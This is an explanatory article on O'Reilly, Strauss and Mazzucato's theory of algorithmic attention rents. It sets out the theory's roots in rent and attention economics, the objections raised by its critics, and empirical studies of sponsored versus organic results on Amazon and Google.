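# Algorithmic attention rents: the theory of O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato

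## The paper and the ideas it builds on

*Algorithmic Attention Rents: A theory of digital platform market power*, by Tim O'Reilly, Ilan Strauss and Mariana Mazzucato, sets out a theory of how large online platforms such as Google, Amazon and Facebook turn their control over what people see into income. They argue that a dominant platform can show users worse results than the best its algorithms could find, keep those users anyway, and profit from doing so. Sellers and websites that used to reach the top of the page because they suited the searcher now have to pay to appear there.

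O'Reilly founded and runs O'Reilly Media, a technology publisher, and helped popularise the terms "open source software" and "Web 2.0". Mazzucato, an economist who writes on innovation and the state, is the founding director of the Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose at University College London (UCL). Strauss, also an economist, led the institute's digital economy research with the other two. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, funded that research, according to the authors' biographies in *Algorithmic Rents* (2024), Cambridge University Press' notice for an online discussion of the paper.

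The institute issued the text in November 2023 as working paper 2023-10, and the peer-reviewed journal *Data & Policy* published it in 2024. Two companion papers apply the theory to Amazon. *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents* (Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato, 2024) examines how the company makes merchants pay for visibility, and the other paper measures where shoppers click. The Gaidar Institute published a Russian book edition in 2026, which Chernovol (2026) reviewed for the publisher in *Kirill Chernovol on M. Mazzucato's book "Rent in the Digital Age"*.

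### Economic rent

In this literature, economic rent is income above what a competitive market would pay, that someone earns by controlling something scarce rather than by adding value. Suppose a company sells a patented pill for $10, and the price falls to $2 once the patent expires and other manufacturers enter. If $2 covers the cost of making the pill plus an ordinary profit, the other $8 was rent, which the company could charge only because the patent kept competitors out.

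That $8 may still have done some good, since the hope of earning it could be the reason the pill exists. The economist Joseph Schumpeter made this point about innovators in general, who earn outsized profits from a new product or method until imitators catch up. The classical economists Adam Smith, David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill wrote about a more lasting kind of income, that of landowners who took a large part of the harvest because they held the land.

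*Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* (O'Reilly, 2024), an essay published in April 2024, after the working paper, names the two kinds of rent. A young platform collects "rising tide" rents while it solves new problems and its users, suppliers and even some competitors also gain. When growth slows, investors still expect the old profits, and the company starts to collect "robber baron" rents by taking more from people who can no longer easily leave. O'Reilly dates this change to the early 2010s. The share of American adults online rose from about 60% in 2000 to nearly 80% in 2011, then stayed at 83% in 2013 and 2014.

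This account works better as a history than as a test, because a company can collect both kinds of rent at once. O'Reilly grants that the internet giants kept innovating, and gives Amazon's cloud computing business as an example. Telling the two rents apart in a given year would require knowing how much of a company's income comes from better service and how much from having a captive market.

O'Reilly was already writing about the problem in *Antitrust regulators are using the wrong tools to break up Big Tech* (2019), where he argued that competition authorities mostly ask whether consumers pay more. Amazon passes that test easily because it is nearly always among the cheaper options. But it also competes with the merchants who sell through it, and it decides which of some 120 million products appear on a screen with room for a handful. O'Reilly expected any abuse to show up first among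 suppliers, as higher fees and advertising they had to buy, and last in consumer prices. He compared the merchants to sharecroppers, who farmed someone else's land and handed over part of the crop. He could not show how much the merchants were being squeezed because company filings lacked the figures, so he asked for disclosure before any break-up.

The term "algorithmic rents" predates the 2023 paper. *Public value and platform governance*, an earlier study of how platforms create and extract value, used it alongside "network monopoly rents". O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato added the claim that the scarce resource the algorithm controls is users' attention.

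### Scarce attention and good-enough choices

Their answer comes from Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long passages from his 1971 essay on the subject. Simon's example was a pair of rabbits his neighbours had bought for their daughter. The rabbits bred, and the neighbourhood soon had many rabbits and little lettuce. Information likewise consumes the attention of the people who receive it, he wrote, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the reader. Simon suggested that his friends include their reading time when calculating what the *New York Times* cost them.

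He also drew from this the design rule that a computer or a new department eases the load on an organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A search engine that reads billions of pages and returns ten links easily meets that standard. People let machines do the sorting because the machines were good at it, and O'Reilly treats the early success of Google and Amazon as a solution to Simon's problem.

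Simon's other contribution is the idea that people choose by setting a standard, looking at options one after another and taking the first that meets it, because they lack the time and information to compare them all and pick the best, as textbook consumers do. He called this "satisficing", from "satisfy" and "suffice". It makes the order of the options matter a great deal. A shopper who wants any well-reviewed kettle under £30 will buy the first one that qualifies and never see the better and cheaper kettle in ninth place. Whoever arranged the list has strongly influenced the purchase without deceiving the shopper about the kettle.

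### Why users pay nothing

A multi-sided platform is a business that brings together distinct groups, such as shoppers, sellers and advertisers, and can charge each differently. The standard theory comes from the French economists Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole. *Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2005) formally defines a market as two-sided if the number of transactions depends on how the platform splits its total charge between the groups, and not only on the size of that total. Makers of video game consoles, for instance, sell the console cheaply and earn their money from game developers. An earlier paper, *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2002), includes a table of such arrangements, in which web portals treat "eyeballs" as the loss leader and advertisers as the source of profit.

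The reason is visible in the simplest version of their model, with a single platform and no fixed fees. The most profitable price for a user is

user price = cost of the transaction − advertiser's payment + mark-up,

where the mark-up is smaller the faster people stop using the service as its price rises. Each user who leaves takes an advertiser's payment along, so the platform counts that payment against the cost of serving the user. Take made-up numbers: a search costs the platform 1 cent, the advertiser pays 5 cents, and the mark-up is 2 cents. The formula gives a price of minus 2 cents. The platform would gladly pay people to search, but cash for searches would attract people who have no interest in the results, and so it stops at zero.

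A price of zero is a common outcome of the model under particular conditions, but the model does not require it. *The Industrial Organization of Markets with Two-Sided Platforms* reports that prices below cost, or even below zero, are widespread but not universal in such industries. A free service also does not prove that anyone is collecting a rent, since a platform with strong competitors may have just as good a reason to charge users nothing.

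Regulators usually test for monopoly by looking for a rise in prices, but they can't do this when users pay no money. O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato instead look at what users lose in time or quality of choice when a platform steers them to results worse than the best it could show. They call this loss "attention rent". They use "pecuniary rent" for the excess money the platform collects from sellers or advertisers because it controls access to those users.

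Rochet and Tirole took the matching of buyers and sellers as given and studied pricing. *"Rich-Get-Richer"? (2025)*, a study of what creators earn on the membership site Patreon, also contrasts classical models, in which prices balance the two sides, with online platforms that mostly allocate attention by algorithm. Its data were not enough to separate the effect of the algorithms from other causes of unequal earnings.

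### Organic and sponsored results

A search page presents its matches as a list, in which two kinds of result compete for places. An organic result gets its position from the platform's own relevance ranking, without payment. A sponsored result is there because someone paid for the position, usually through an auction. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, warned as graduate students that an advertising business does not always have the same goals as a good search service, in an appendix to their 1998 paper on the search engine titled "Advertising and mixed motives".

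For some years Google kept advertisements visibly separate from organic results. When the company went public in 2004, a results page had ten organic links, up to three paid listings above them and a column of advertisements at the side. O'Reilly's 2019 essay reproduces a June 2010 results page for the Dutch word for car insurance, saved by the Dutch search consultant Eduard Blacquière. The advertisements at the top have a tinted background and those at the side are in a narrower column, so a reader can easily skip both. By 2019 the block of advertisements at the top had grown and Google had removed the tint. When a search on a phone returned advertisements, the user nearly always had to scroll to reach the first organic link.

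Blacquière also collected click studies, in which the likelihood of a click on the first organic result fell from over 40% in 2010 to under 20% in 2014. O'Reilly attributes this drop to page design alone, which is probably too strong, because Google was also adding its own answer boxes in that period, and those take clicks from websites too. O'Reilly also notes that only about 6% of Google's results pages carried any advertising. The change affects commercial searches, where a local shop and a national chain compete for the same customer.

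In O'Reilly's later account, advertising went from a complement that ran beside the results to a substitute for them. Google has since partly reversed this change in layout. In October 2025 it began to group text advertisements under a single "Sponsored results" label that stays on screen as the user scrolls. Each group has at most four advertisements and a button to hide them. Android Authority's *Google Search now lets you hide sponsored results, kind of* (2025) points out that the button sits beneath the advertisements, so the user has to scroll past them first. Clearer labels help readers who want to avoid advertisements, but they do not move the organic results up the page.

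### Zuboff, Doctorow and Newman

The best-known critique of the big internet platforms is Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Zuboff argues that they extract data by recording what people do, use it to predict what those people will do next, and sell the predictions to businesses that want to influence them. O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato think that attention is the scarce resource and that data mainly helps a platform direct it. When a shopper searches for batteries, for example, Amazon can put a paid and inferior product at the top without knowing anything about the shopper, so a strict privacy law could leave the practice untouched. Chernovol objects that their theory leaves out the value personal data can have as a commodity in its own right.

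The writer Cory Doctorow rejects Zuboff's account more flatly. He uses the word "enshittification" for a decline in which a platform first serves its users well, then favours business customers at the users' expense, and finally takes from both for its shareholders. In *Big Tech's "attention rents"*, published on 3 November 2023, he welcomed the working paper as a precise description of one form of this decline. He argues that the theory of surveillance capitalism credits advertisers with something close to mind control, when dominance is a sufficient explanation. If Google handles 90% of searches and its map lists only fake locksmiths, people will conclude that no real ones are left, and the real ones will go out of business.

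The two theories are largely compatible, but they differ in scope and form. Doctorow defines rent as income from owning something that others need in order to produce, which covers far more than income above a competitive level. He also describes a sequence of stages, whereas O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato want a measurable quantity, such as how many places a product has jumped because its seller paid. He liked those measurements, partly for legal reasons. He reads the Supreme Court's 2018 American Express ruling as allowing a platform to mistreat one side of its market so long as the other side benefits, and evidence that shoppers and sellers both lose would get around that. But when a feed is bad, he noted, a regulator has to work out whether the company is extracting rents or is merely incompetent at filtering spam and guessing what people want. He singled out for praise the proposal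 that platforms disclose the metrics they use internally, which is meant to help regulators tell the difference.

John Newman, a law professor at the University of Memphis, disputes Zuboff's picture of a lawless frontier and the common belief that technology made markets for attention inevitable. In *Attention Capitalism*, a *Stanford Law Review* article, Newman (2026) examines American contract, property, privacy, tax and antitrust law and finds that courts and agencies have repeatedly favoured businesses that depend on attention. For example, judges enforced YouTube's one-sided terms of service against video creators on the ground that the service was free, while regulators let Google buy the site and then steer searchers towards it.

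O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato explain how a platform uses its hold on attention, while Newman explains how the law helped it gain that hold. They also differ on where the harm begins. Under the theory of attention rents, a platform that always showed the best available result would collect no such rent, however many hours people spent on it. Newman objects to the mass extraction and sale of attention itself, and his remedies include hard limits on how much attention companies may take and a tax on its sale.

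## How control of attention becomes income: the argument and its objections

By O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato's definition, a platform collects an attention rent when it allocates users' attention less well than it could. A search engine collects one if it could put the right page first but puts a different page there for its own benefit, but not if its results are poor because nobody yet knows how to return better ones.

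Economic rent in the ordinary sense is measured against a different benchmark, what a competitive market would pay. A platform with many rivals might also fall short of its technical best, for instance because the most accurate ranking costs too much to run on every search, so a shortfall doesn't prove market power by itself. O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato connect the two with a five-step argument. Most of the objections below come from economics and antitrust in general, because few critics have answered the paper directly in print. Chernovol's review is the main exception.

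### Users follow the ranking

The argument starts from two habits of users. Position bias is the tendency to click whatever appears first or most prominently, regardless of its quality. Algorithmic authority is the habit of accepting an algorithm's ranking or answer in place of one's own judgement. In a 2024 talk at a competition law and economics conference, *Can advertising on Amazon create harms?*, Strauss cited a finding that the part of a page visible without scrolling gets 57% of viewing time.

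An invented example shows what these habits can cost. A results page has five slots, which draw 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8% of clicks, and position alone decides where people click. The five products are worth 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 to users. With the best product first and the worst last, the average click is worth

(0.40 × 10) + (0.25 × 9) + (0.15 × 8) + (0.12 × 7) + (0.08 × 6) = 8.77.

Now the platform sells the top slot to the worst product, and the other four each move down one place. The average click is worth 7.77. Users have lost 1 per click, and that loss is the attention rent.

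Real shoppers are less passive than this. They scroll, read reviews and learn to skip advertisements. Economists in the tradition of George Stigler, the Chicago economist who wrote about search in 1961, would expect buyers who can easily look around to correct for a bad ranking themselves. Later economists, among them Steven Salop and Joseph Stiglitz, showed that even perfectly rational buyers can pay too much when information is hard to get, because each seller gains some power over the people who stop looking. But their result depends on search being hard, and the web made it very easy to find another seller.

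Strauss replies, using Simon's point about overload, that sellers are now easy to find but nobody can compare thousands of them, so people let the algorithm judge them. He likens algorithms to the institutions in Simon's 1947 book on administration, which direct people's attention and lead them to accept others' recommendations.

The loss is smaller when more users notice that the top product is bad. If half the people who would have clicked it skip to the second slot, the average click in the example is worth 8.57, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.2.

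### Good organic results earned the trust

People formed these habits when the results were good enough to justify them, and O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato judge the companies against that record. If a platform promised and demonstrated that its algorithm allocates attention as well as it can, the authors treat a gap between the organic and the paid order as a sign of rent-seeking.

Chernovol objects that a company may now be aiming for a mixture of quality and revenue, whatever it once promised. The gap would then reflect its business model and need not be an abuse. To call it a rent, someone would have to show that users didn't get what they expected and that the results got worse, not just different. Chernovol also finds the word "best" imprecise, since the best result varies with the user and the task, so a measurement can easily turn into an opinion about how things ought to be.

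O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato partly answer this by taking the standard from the platform itself. In Strauss's account, the organic algorithm is the constant against which sellers compete. It already weighs price, quality, relevance, recency and user behaviour, so a regulator who uses it as the benchmark does not have to decide which kettle is best.

That works only as far as the organic ranking is accurate, and the ranking isn't neutral. A product at the top gets clicks partly because it is at the top, and an algorithm that learns from clicks may then keep it there. A new product has no history of clicks. Suppose the fifth product in the example is new, and the platform rates it at 6 when it is truly worth 11. If it stays in last place, the average click is worth 9.17. If its seller buys the top slot, the average rises to 9.77, the highest possible for this page. A test based on organic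 rank would still show a fall from 8.77 to 7.77.

| Who gets the top slot | True value per click | Value per click if organic rank is right |
|---|---|---|
| Best-ranked product, unpaid | 8.77 | 8.77 |
| Worst product, paid | 7.77 | 7.77 |
| Best-ranked product, paid | 8.77 | 8.77 |
| Best-ranked product, unpaid, with the underrated newcomer last | 9.17 | 8.77 |
| Underrated newcomer, paid | 9.77 | 7.77 |

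The organic benchmark is therefore more reliable for established products with thousands of reviews than for new or unusual ones. Even for established products, a single purchase proves little, and a regulator would want to see whether buyers are less satisfied on average with sponsored products than with organic ones.

### Dominant platforms can afford worse results

The theory depends most on the claim that a dominant platform can make its results worse without losing enough users or sales to make this unprofitable. Many antitrust scholars would doubt this, arguing that "competition is just a click away". Strauss quotes a passage by Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading American authority on antitrust law, who points out that online shoppers can easily compare prices and move to another site with a mouse click. Someone who bought dish detergent from a large online seller last month can just as well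 buy it elsewhere today.

Hovenkamp's point was general, not a reply to the theory of attention rents. In *Antitrust and eMarkets*, Hovenkamp (2025) also frames the question in a way that leaves room for the theory. He asks where consumers and suppliers can realistically turn, and whether the firms there can keep one another's prices close to their costs. The answer can differ between the two groups, because a shopper can open another website in a second while a merchant whose customers all search on Amazon can't take them along.

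Strauss and colleagues reply that the click-away argument assumes users notice when results get worse. To notice, a shopper would have to make the comparison she left to the algorithm. Users may therefore keep clicking on inferior advertisements that the platform puts first. Accordingly, the three define a dominant platform as one that can disregard the full information content of its ecosystem and still profit. Strauss also cites a legal precedent, *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), in which the US Supreme Court accepted that high information and switching costs could give a company power over its existing customers even if it faced competition for new ones.

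*Platform-Controlled Search and Distortions in Attention Allocation*, a Tinbergen Institute discussion paper by Cai, Gautier and Wolthoff (2026), works out when such a strategy is profitable. It models a monopoly platform that earns a share of its sellers' profits. Some sellers offer mass-market products that every buyer finds acceptable, while others offer better niche products, such as specialist tools, that only some buyers want. The platform decides how many of each a buyer sees. A buyer who sees only one suitable product pays its full value to her, so the seller keeps the whole gain from the sale. If she sees two or more, the sellers cut their prices to compete for her.

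Let *m* be the average number of suitable niche products that a buyer sees. The number varies at random around this average, following a Poisson distribution, so that

chance of exactly one = *m*e^(−*m*)

chance of two or more = 1 − e^(−*m*) − *m*e^(−*m*).

The chance of seeing exactly one peaks at about 37%, when *m* = 1. The chance of seeing two or more keeps rising, from 26% at *m* = 1 to 95% at *m* = 4.8. Buyers gain their share of the niche products' extra value when they see at least two, but the platform profits most from that value when they see exactly one. The platform therefore shows niche products until *m* is slightly above 1 and fills the remaining places with mass-market ones.

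Cai and colleagues then calculated the loss. For Amazon, they assumed that a buyer looks at 20 products and that 24% of niche offers suit her. In the model, a platform acting in the buyers' interest would give all 20 places to niche sellers. The profit-seeking platform gives them about four, and buyers lose 63% of the benefit they could have had. For Google, with ten results, the loss is 44%. These figures are illustrations, because Cai and colleagues calculated the platforms' behaviour from the model rather than observing it. The 24% rests partly on Amazon's book sales in 2008. They also had no direct estimate of how much more buyers value a niche product than a mass-market one, and their assumption implies 8.6 times as much in the Amazon case.

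Both figures also assume that buyers cannot leave. If they can, the platform has to keep them satisfied to have anyone to sell to, so the loss shrinks. It disappears if enough buyers respond to the quality of the results. Searching harder on the same platform does not reduce the loss, because a buyer who scrolls further mostly sees more mass-market products. In this model, the click-away argument therefore holds only for users who leave the platform.

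Strauss himself told an audience that more competition was unlikely to solve many online harms, and he left open whether poorer information and narrower choice stem from market power at all. This is awkward for the theory, because if ten competing shopping sites could all profit from position bias, shoppers would still lose, but the sites' income would not be a rent in the economist's sense. The problem would then be a matter for consumer protection more than antitrust, and Strauss and colleagues explore both.

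### Slower growth gives them a reason

O'Reilly's "robber baron" rents begin when user growth slows, since a platform then has fewer potential users left to deter with poor results. The model by Cai and colleagues contains a similar effect. Their platform distorts its results less when better results would attract or keep more buyers relative to the number it already has. They expect a subscription service such as Spotify to distort its recommendations less, since its income depends more directly on satisfied listeners.

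O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato describe two ways in which a platform can lower the quality of what users see. It can change what the organic algorithm optimises for, for example from what users value to what keeps them scrolling, or it can keep the algorithm as it is and displace its results with paid ones. The first is much harder to detect by comparing paid results with organic ones, because the organic results used as the benchmark have also got worse and there is no gap to find. They therefore also propose comparing a dominant platform's organic results with those of competitors that depend more on keeping their users.

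*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026), published in September and revised in October, suggests the opposite. In its model, people who post videos want an audience, so a platform can reward a good creator by showing the work to people who have no interest in the subject. Those viewers waste their time, but the larger audience encourages the creator to make better videos, which interested viewers enjoy.

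The platform can also pay the creator in cash, and its choice depends on what advertising earns. Suppose a minute of exposure to uninterested viewers is worth 3p to the creator, and the platform could have sold that minute to an advertiser for 2p. Giving the creator exposure costs the platform 2p in lost advertising, which is less than the 3p it would have to pay in cash. If the advertising price rises to 4p, cash becomes cheaper, so the platform pays the 3p and stops recommending the creator to those viewers. Chen and colleagues conclude that, all else equal, more profitable advertising makes recommendations more accurate. They add that privacy rules that weaken targeted advertising could make recommendations worse.

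This counts against the idea that a platform corrupts its organic algorithm as advertising becomes more lucrative. But it does not show that the feed as a whole improves. For a given quality of the videos viewers want, the model fixes the total time they spend on unwanted videos and advertisements combined, so fewer unwanted videos leave room for more advertisements. The mechanism also fits YouTube, which pays its creators, much better than Amazon, where sellers pay the platform.

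Entertainment is a hard case for the definition. A feed has no query to answer, so there is no obvious best result, a difficulty that O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato concede. Using the same model, Chen and colleagues find that even a planner who cared only about viewers would show some people videos they don't want, to encourage creators. The best feed for one person therefore differs from the best arrangement for everybody.

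They also consider a platform that knows exactly how much each viewer values quality. Its recommendations match the planner's, but it adds advertisements until viewers gain nothing from using it, so looking only at its recommendations would reveal no fault. Under the model's conditions, an advertising-funded platform that doesn't know viewers' tastes excludes some less able creators whom the planner would include, and gives no creator more exposure than the planner would.

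The user's own instructions could serve as one standard for judging feeds. The authors want platforms to offer lasting preference settings. If a platform drops such a setting without telling the user, it is clearly providing a worse feed than it could.

### Sellers buy back their visibility

The money comes from the sellers, who now have to buy places they once earned. Suppose every seller in the example earns £1 per click. The best product's seller would lose 15 clicks in every 100 by dropping from the first slot to the second, so it will pay up to £15 to prevent that. The worst product's seller would gain 32 clicks by moving from last place to first, so it will pay up to £32 and win the first slot.

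The best product keeps the slot only if its seller earns at least a little over twice as much per click as this rival. At £2.50 a click, the slot is worth £37.50 to that seller, who can outbid the rival by paying just over £32. Users then see the same page as before and the average click is still worth 8.77, so there is no attention rent. Yet the seller now pays for a position that used to be free. Attention rent can also arise without any extra charge to sellers, as when a platform lets its organic ranking decay to save money.

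A defender of advertising would say that these payments buy something useful. In Stigler's tradition, an advertisement tells buyers about an offer they did not know of and saves them the search. Strauss replies that Amazon's algorithm has already ranked the products, and he questions whether an advertisement for one of them adds information. He also borrows the economist Phillip Nelson's point that an advertisement can't tell people how much they will like a product they can judge only by using it. Both points are weaker for an underrated new product, because the seller knows a good deal about it that the algorithm has little data on. Cai and colleagues likewise see sponsored places as a way for good niche sellers to recover exposure that the platform has withheld.

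A Google search for "buy new tires" is harder to judge than a search for facts, because the searcher wants a shop and most of the advertisers are shops. Suppose four tyre retailers have paid to appear above the organic links. One may be a local garage with the right size in stock, which is more useful to the searcher than an unpaid link to a buying guide. Another may have outbid the others because its high prices earn it more on each sale. A third may be a national chain that is also the first organic result, so its advertisement takes up space without adding anything.

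For cases like the chain, O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato propose that an organic link should come before an advertisement that only repeats it. This rule doesn't distinguish the garage from the expensive shop. To do that, someone would need to know what the searchers eventually paid and whether they returned to the results page to try again.

Even a payment that brings users no benefit may not be a rent. Platforms spend heavily on servers and engineers, took large risks before they made a profit, and charge users nothing. Newman describes this as an exchange in which companies supply services and people supply attention. On that view, the £32 could be an ordinary return on investment, or the advertiser's share of the cost of a free search engine.

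O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato accept that some rents reward innovation, and they regard revenue and profit alone as poor measures of a platform's power. That is a reason to look at attention, because one can estimate a loss of attention without knowing the company's costs. But the estimate doesn't show how much of the money is rent. The seller in the example pays £32. If providing the service costs £32, including an ordinary profit, none of that payment is rent. If it costs £12, £20 of the payment is rent, even though the results page looks the same.

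## Evidence from Amazon, Google and social media

O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato propose five tests for whether a platform is collecting attention rents:

- Does a paid product appear much higher than the platform's own organic ranking would place it?
- Does an advertisement tell users anything that the organic results do not?
- Are the results worse than those of less dominant rivals?
- Does the platform leave out information that shops in a competitive market would show?
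- Does the ad load exceed what the platform needs to earn a competitive return?

Most of the published evidence concerns the rank and price of products on Amazon, which researchers can collect from the site's public pages. Testing for a competitive return would require cost data that companies rarely publish.

### What shoppers click on

In *Behind the Clicks* (2023), Rock, Strauss and colleagues examined which products attract clicks on Amazon. A revised version appeared in the journal *Information Economics and Policy* in 2024. They studied the three most-clicked products for each of more than 2,000 search queries. A product's position in the list is only a rough measure of its visibility, since a large panel in second place may catch the eye before a small tile in first. They adjusted each position for its prominence on the screen and called the result "attention share". To measure relevance,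 they used Amazon's own organic ranking. They then used a regression to estimate how clicks vary with attention share, relevance or price when the other two are held constant.

Both prominence and relevance strongly predicted clicks. Among the most-clicked products, advertised ones were on average 17% more expensive and one-third less relevant than organic ones. Advertisements typically fill four of the five most prominent spots, where shoppers were also less sensitive to price and relevance. The 2023 working paper went further, reporting that neither a higher price nor lower relevance significantly swayed users there. The published wording makes the theory more credible because it allows that shoppers still notice a bad offer in those spots.

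These results are correlations. Amazon gives good positions to products it expects people to click, so some of the apparent effect of position may be due to the products themselves. Clicking also takes almost no effort, and a shopper who opens an overpriced listing may go back and buy a different product. The 17% figure is based only on products that attracted clicks, so it leaves out any expensive advertisement that everyone skipped.

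Yu (2024), in *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, deals with the first two problems by tracking sales. Yu recorded the first page of Amazon's results for several thousand popular search terms six times a day for two months in 2022, over a million searches in total. A product's organic ranking changed from day to day, and Yu found that its sales changed too. Products in the top advertisements cost 16% more than comparable organic results, close to the figure from *Behind the Clicks*.

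Shoppers pay some attention to whether a listing is labelled as sponsored. A field study on a mobile shopping app, *Do Sellers Benefit from Sponsored Product Listings?*, compared sponsored and organic listings of the same product in the same position. Near the top of the page, shoppers preferred the organic listing, apparently because they found it more credible. Further down, they were indifferent. This is good evidence for algorithmic authority, since the two listings differed only in who had chosen the position. A clearly labelled advertisement therefore does less damage than its position alone would suggest.

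### Where the advertised products rank

A search for baby wipes on Amazon's American site returned four advertisements before the first organic result. One advertised a product that also came second in the organic results, so it added nothing. The other three products were not in the organic top five. The four advertised products cost $25.80 on average, against $18.83 for the first four organic ones.

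*Sponsored is the New Organic* (Dash, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct application so far of the test that compares paid and organic rank. The researchers simulated 4,800 searches on Amazon's sites in the United States, India, Germany and France, and collected every page of results so that they could find each advertised product's organic rank. In 87% of ordinary searches, across all product categories, at least one advertisement came before the first organic result. The products in these top advertisements had an average organic rank beyond 100 for most queries. In the United States, 46% of these products did not appear organically on the first three pages.

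The average ranks depend partly on the length of the organic list. Dash and colleagues ranked any product missing from the list as if it were at the end, so a longer list makes the same advertisement seem worse. The share of advertised products missing from the first three pages does not have this problem.

They also state that the top advertisements were at least 50% more expensive than the top organic results in more than half of cases, but this counts only searches in which the advertisements were more expensive. When all searches are included, the share falls to about 45% for those they ran within a single product category. Some of the more expensive listings may be bigger packs. Average star ratings did not differ consistently. In the single-category searches, the advertised products had lower ratings than the organic ones 44% of the time in the United States and 60% of the time in France.

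Whether an advertisement counts as relevant depends heavily on the standard used. Consumers' Checkbook, an American consumer group, found that Amazon's advertisements nearly always matched the search terms. For example, a search for batteries did not bring up advertisements for socks. A product ranked 150th in the organic results for "batteries" would pass that test but still fail the comparison of ranks.

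Advertising on Amazon seems to help complete newcomers less than it helps products with existing sales challenge the leaders, although Amazon presents it as a way for new sellers to be seen. In the audit by Dash and colleagues, nearly half of the top advertised products had more than 1,000 customer ratings, while the median product had between 8 and 57, depending on the country. Yu, however, found that advertising raises the visibility of less established products. The two findings are compatible because Dash and colleagues compared advertised products with everything in the list, much of which hardly sells, while Yu compared them with organic results in similar positions, which are mostly bestsellers.

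Amazon's organic ranking learns from clicks, which also complicates measuring the gap between a product's paid and organic rank over time. A seller who buys enough clicks may raise the product's organic rank too, and the gap will then narrow even though shoppers see the same thing as before.

### How many advertisements there are

The Los Angeles Times article *Amazon ads are a booming business* (2019) reported that Amazon had started putting three advertisements at the top of its search results in September 2019, up from two. In Yu's 2022 data, the first four places were usually sponsored. A standard desktop page had 60 product places, of which 12 were advertisements.

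In the results Dash and colleagues collected, advertisements made up about 25% of everything listed for ordinary searches in the United States and 21% across the whole collection, much closer to Yu's 20% than their published figure is. They put the sponsored share at nearly 30% of all results, but their percentages divide the number of advertisements by the number of organic results.

More recently, a commentator on the podcast Retail Media Breakfast Club gave a much higher figure for Amazon, 25 advertisements per page load. The commentator gave no method, but the figure included video placements and rows of products that scroll sideways. Yu did not count such rows.

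| Source | What it counted | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | Places at the top of the results, 2019 | 3, up from 2 |
| Yu | Standard places on the first desktop page, 2022 | 12 of 60 |
| Rock and colleagues | The five most prominent places, 2023 | Typically 4 |
| Dash and colleagues | All pages of ordinary US searches | About 25% |
| Retail Media Breakfast Club | All formats on one page, including video | 25 |

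Ads' share of the five most prominent places matters more for a theory about attention than their share of the whole page. If ads make up 20% of a page but most of them sit where people look first, they take far more than 20% of people's attention.

None of these counts shows that the advertising load is higher than competition would allow. Smaller platforms sell a lot of advertising too. Yu presented a later version of the study in October 2024, with slides showing that advertising revenue grew 28% at Walmart in 2023 and 24% at Amazon. The grocery delivery company Instacart earned nearly 30% of its revenue from advertising that year. If shops with much less power over their customers also fill their pages with paid results, heavy advertising alone is weak evidence of dominance. Running the same searches on Amazon and several smaller shops would help to settle this, but the Amazon studies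 discussed here looked only at Amazon.

### What would happen without advertisements

Yu's main contribution is to estimate what would change if Amazon replaced all its sponsored results with organic ones. Yu built a model of shoppers, sellers and Amazon, fitted it to the data, and then ran it without advertising. Consumer surplus is what shoppers gain from their purchases beyond the price they pay.

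| Change after removing advertisements | Commission stays the same | Amazon raises its commission |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus | +12.6% | −4.3% |
| Seller profits | +14.1% | −8.4% |

If the commission stays the same, shoppers and sellers both gain, because poorer products disappear from the top and sellers no longer pass the cost of advertising on in their prices. Amazon loses 14.8% of its revenue, so it would want to charge sellers more in another way. The model predicts that it would raise its commission, now 15% or 17% of the price for most of the products Yu studied, by 4.7 percentage points. This increase would leave shoppers and sellers worse off than they are today.

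Advertising currently holds down Amazon's commission. Suppose a seller charges £20 for a lamp that costs £12 to make and deliver. At a commission of 15%, the seller keeps £5 and can spend up to that much on advertising per sale. At 20%, the seller keeps £4 and bids less for advertisements. Amazon therefore loses some advertising revenue when it raises the commission, a restraint it would not face without advertisements.

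The fixed-commission result supports the theory of attention rents quite strongly. Yu measured value to shoppers from what they bought, without assuming that Amazon's ranking was right, and found that sponsored products gave them less value on average than organic ones in similar positions. The other result weakens any case for simply banning advertisements. It also suggests that Amazon could collect much of the same money from sellers through a commission, without showing shoppers worse results.

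Removing advertisements helped shoppers in nearly 40% of product markets, even after the commission rose. Advertising did more good in markets where few products were established and products differed more, and where the organic ranking also tended to be a worse guide to what shoppers valued.

Yu varied the number of sponsored places and found that shoppers and sellers would each do best with fewer than the current number, but more than zero. Yu therefore prefers a cap to a ban. Yu's study is the closest the literature comes to testing for excessive ad load, although it measures the load against the interests of shoppers and sellers rather than against a competitive return.

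The model assumes that shoppers can judge what a product is worth to them, whereas the theory of attention rents assumes that they trust whatever the algorithm puts first. The true loss is larger than Yu's estimate if such trust leads shoppers to buy advertised products, since their purchases make those products look better than they are, but smaller if shoppers avoid advertisements out of dislike. Yu's main findings held in several versions of the model that partly relax the assumption. The model also leaves out the relevance scores that Amazon uses in its auctions, which could understate the benefits of advertising, and it covers only the short run, before sellers join or leave.

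By contrast, a field experiment by Vibhanshu Abhishek, Kinshuk Jerath and Siddhartha Sharma, announced by Columbia Business School (2025), found that sponsored listings benefit shoppers and retailers. An experiment is a better guide than a model to how people respond to a page. But if shoppers with and without advertisements see the same prices, it cannot show whether the cost of advertising has raised prices for both groups.

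### The cases against Amazon

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon in 2023 for illegally maintaining a monopoly. In their complaint, they accuse the company of replacing relevant organic results with paid ones and of deliberately increasing "junk ads". Dash and colleagues report that the complaint also cites internal studies in which Amazon found that extra advertising revenue outweighs the sales lost because of worse results. If that is accurate, Amazon has measured the trade-off at the centre of the theory.

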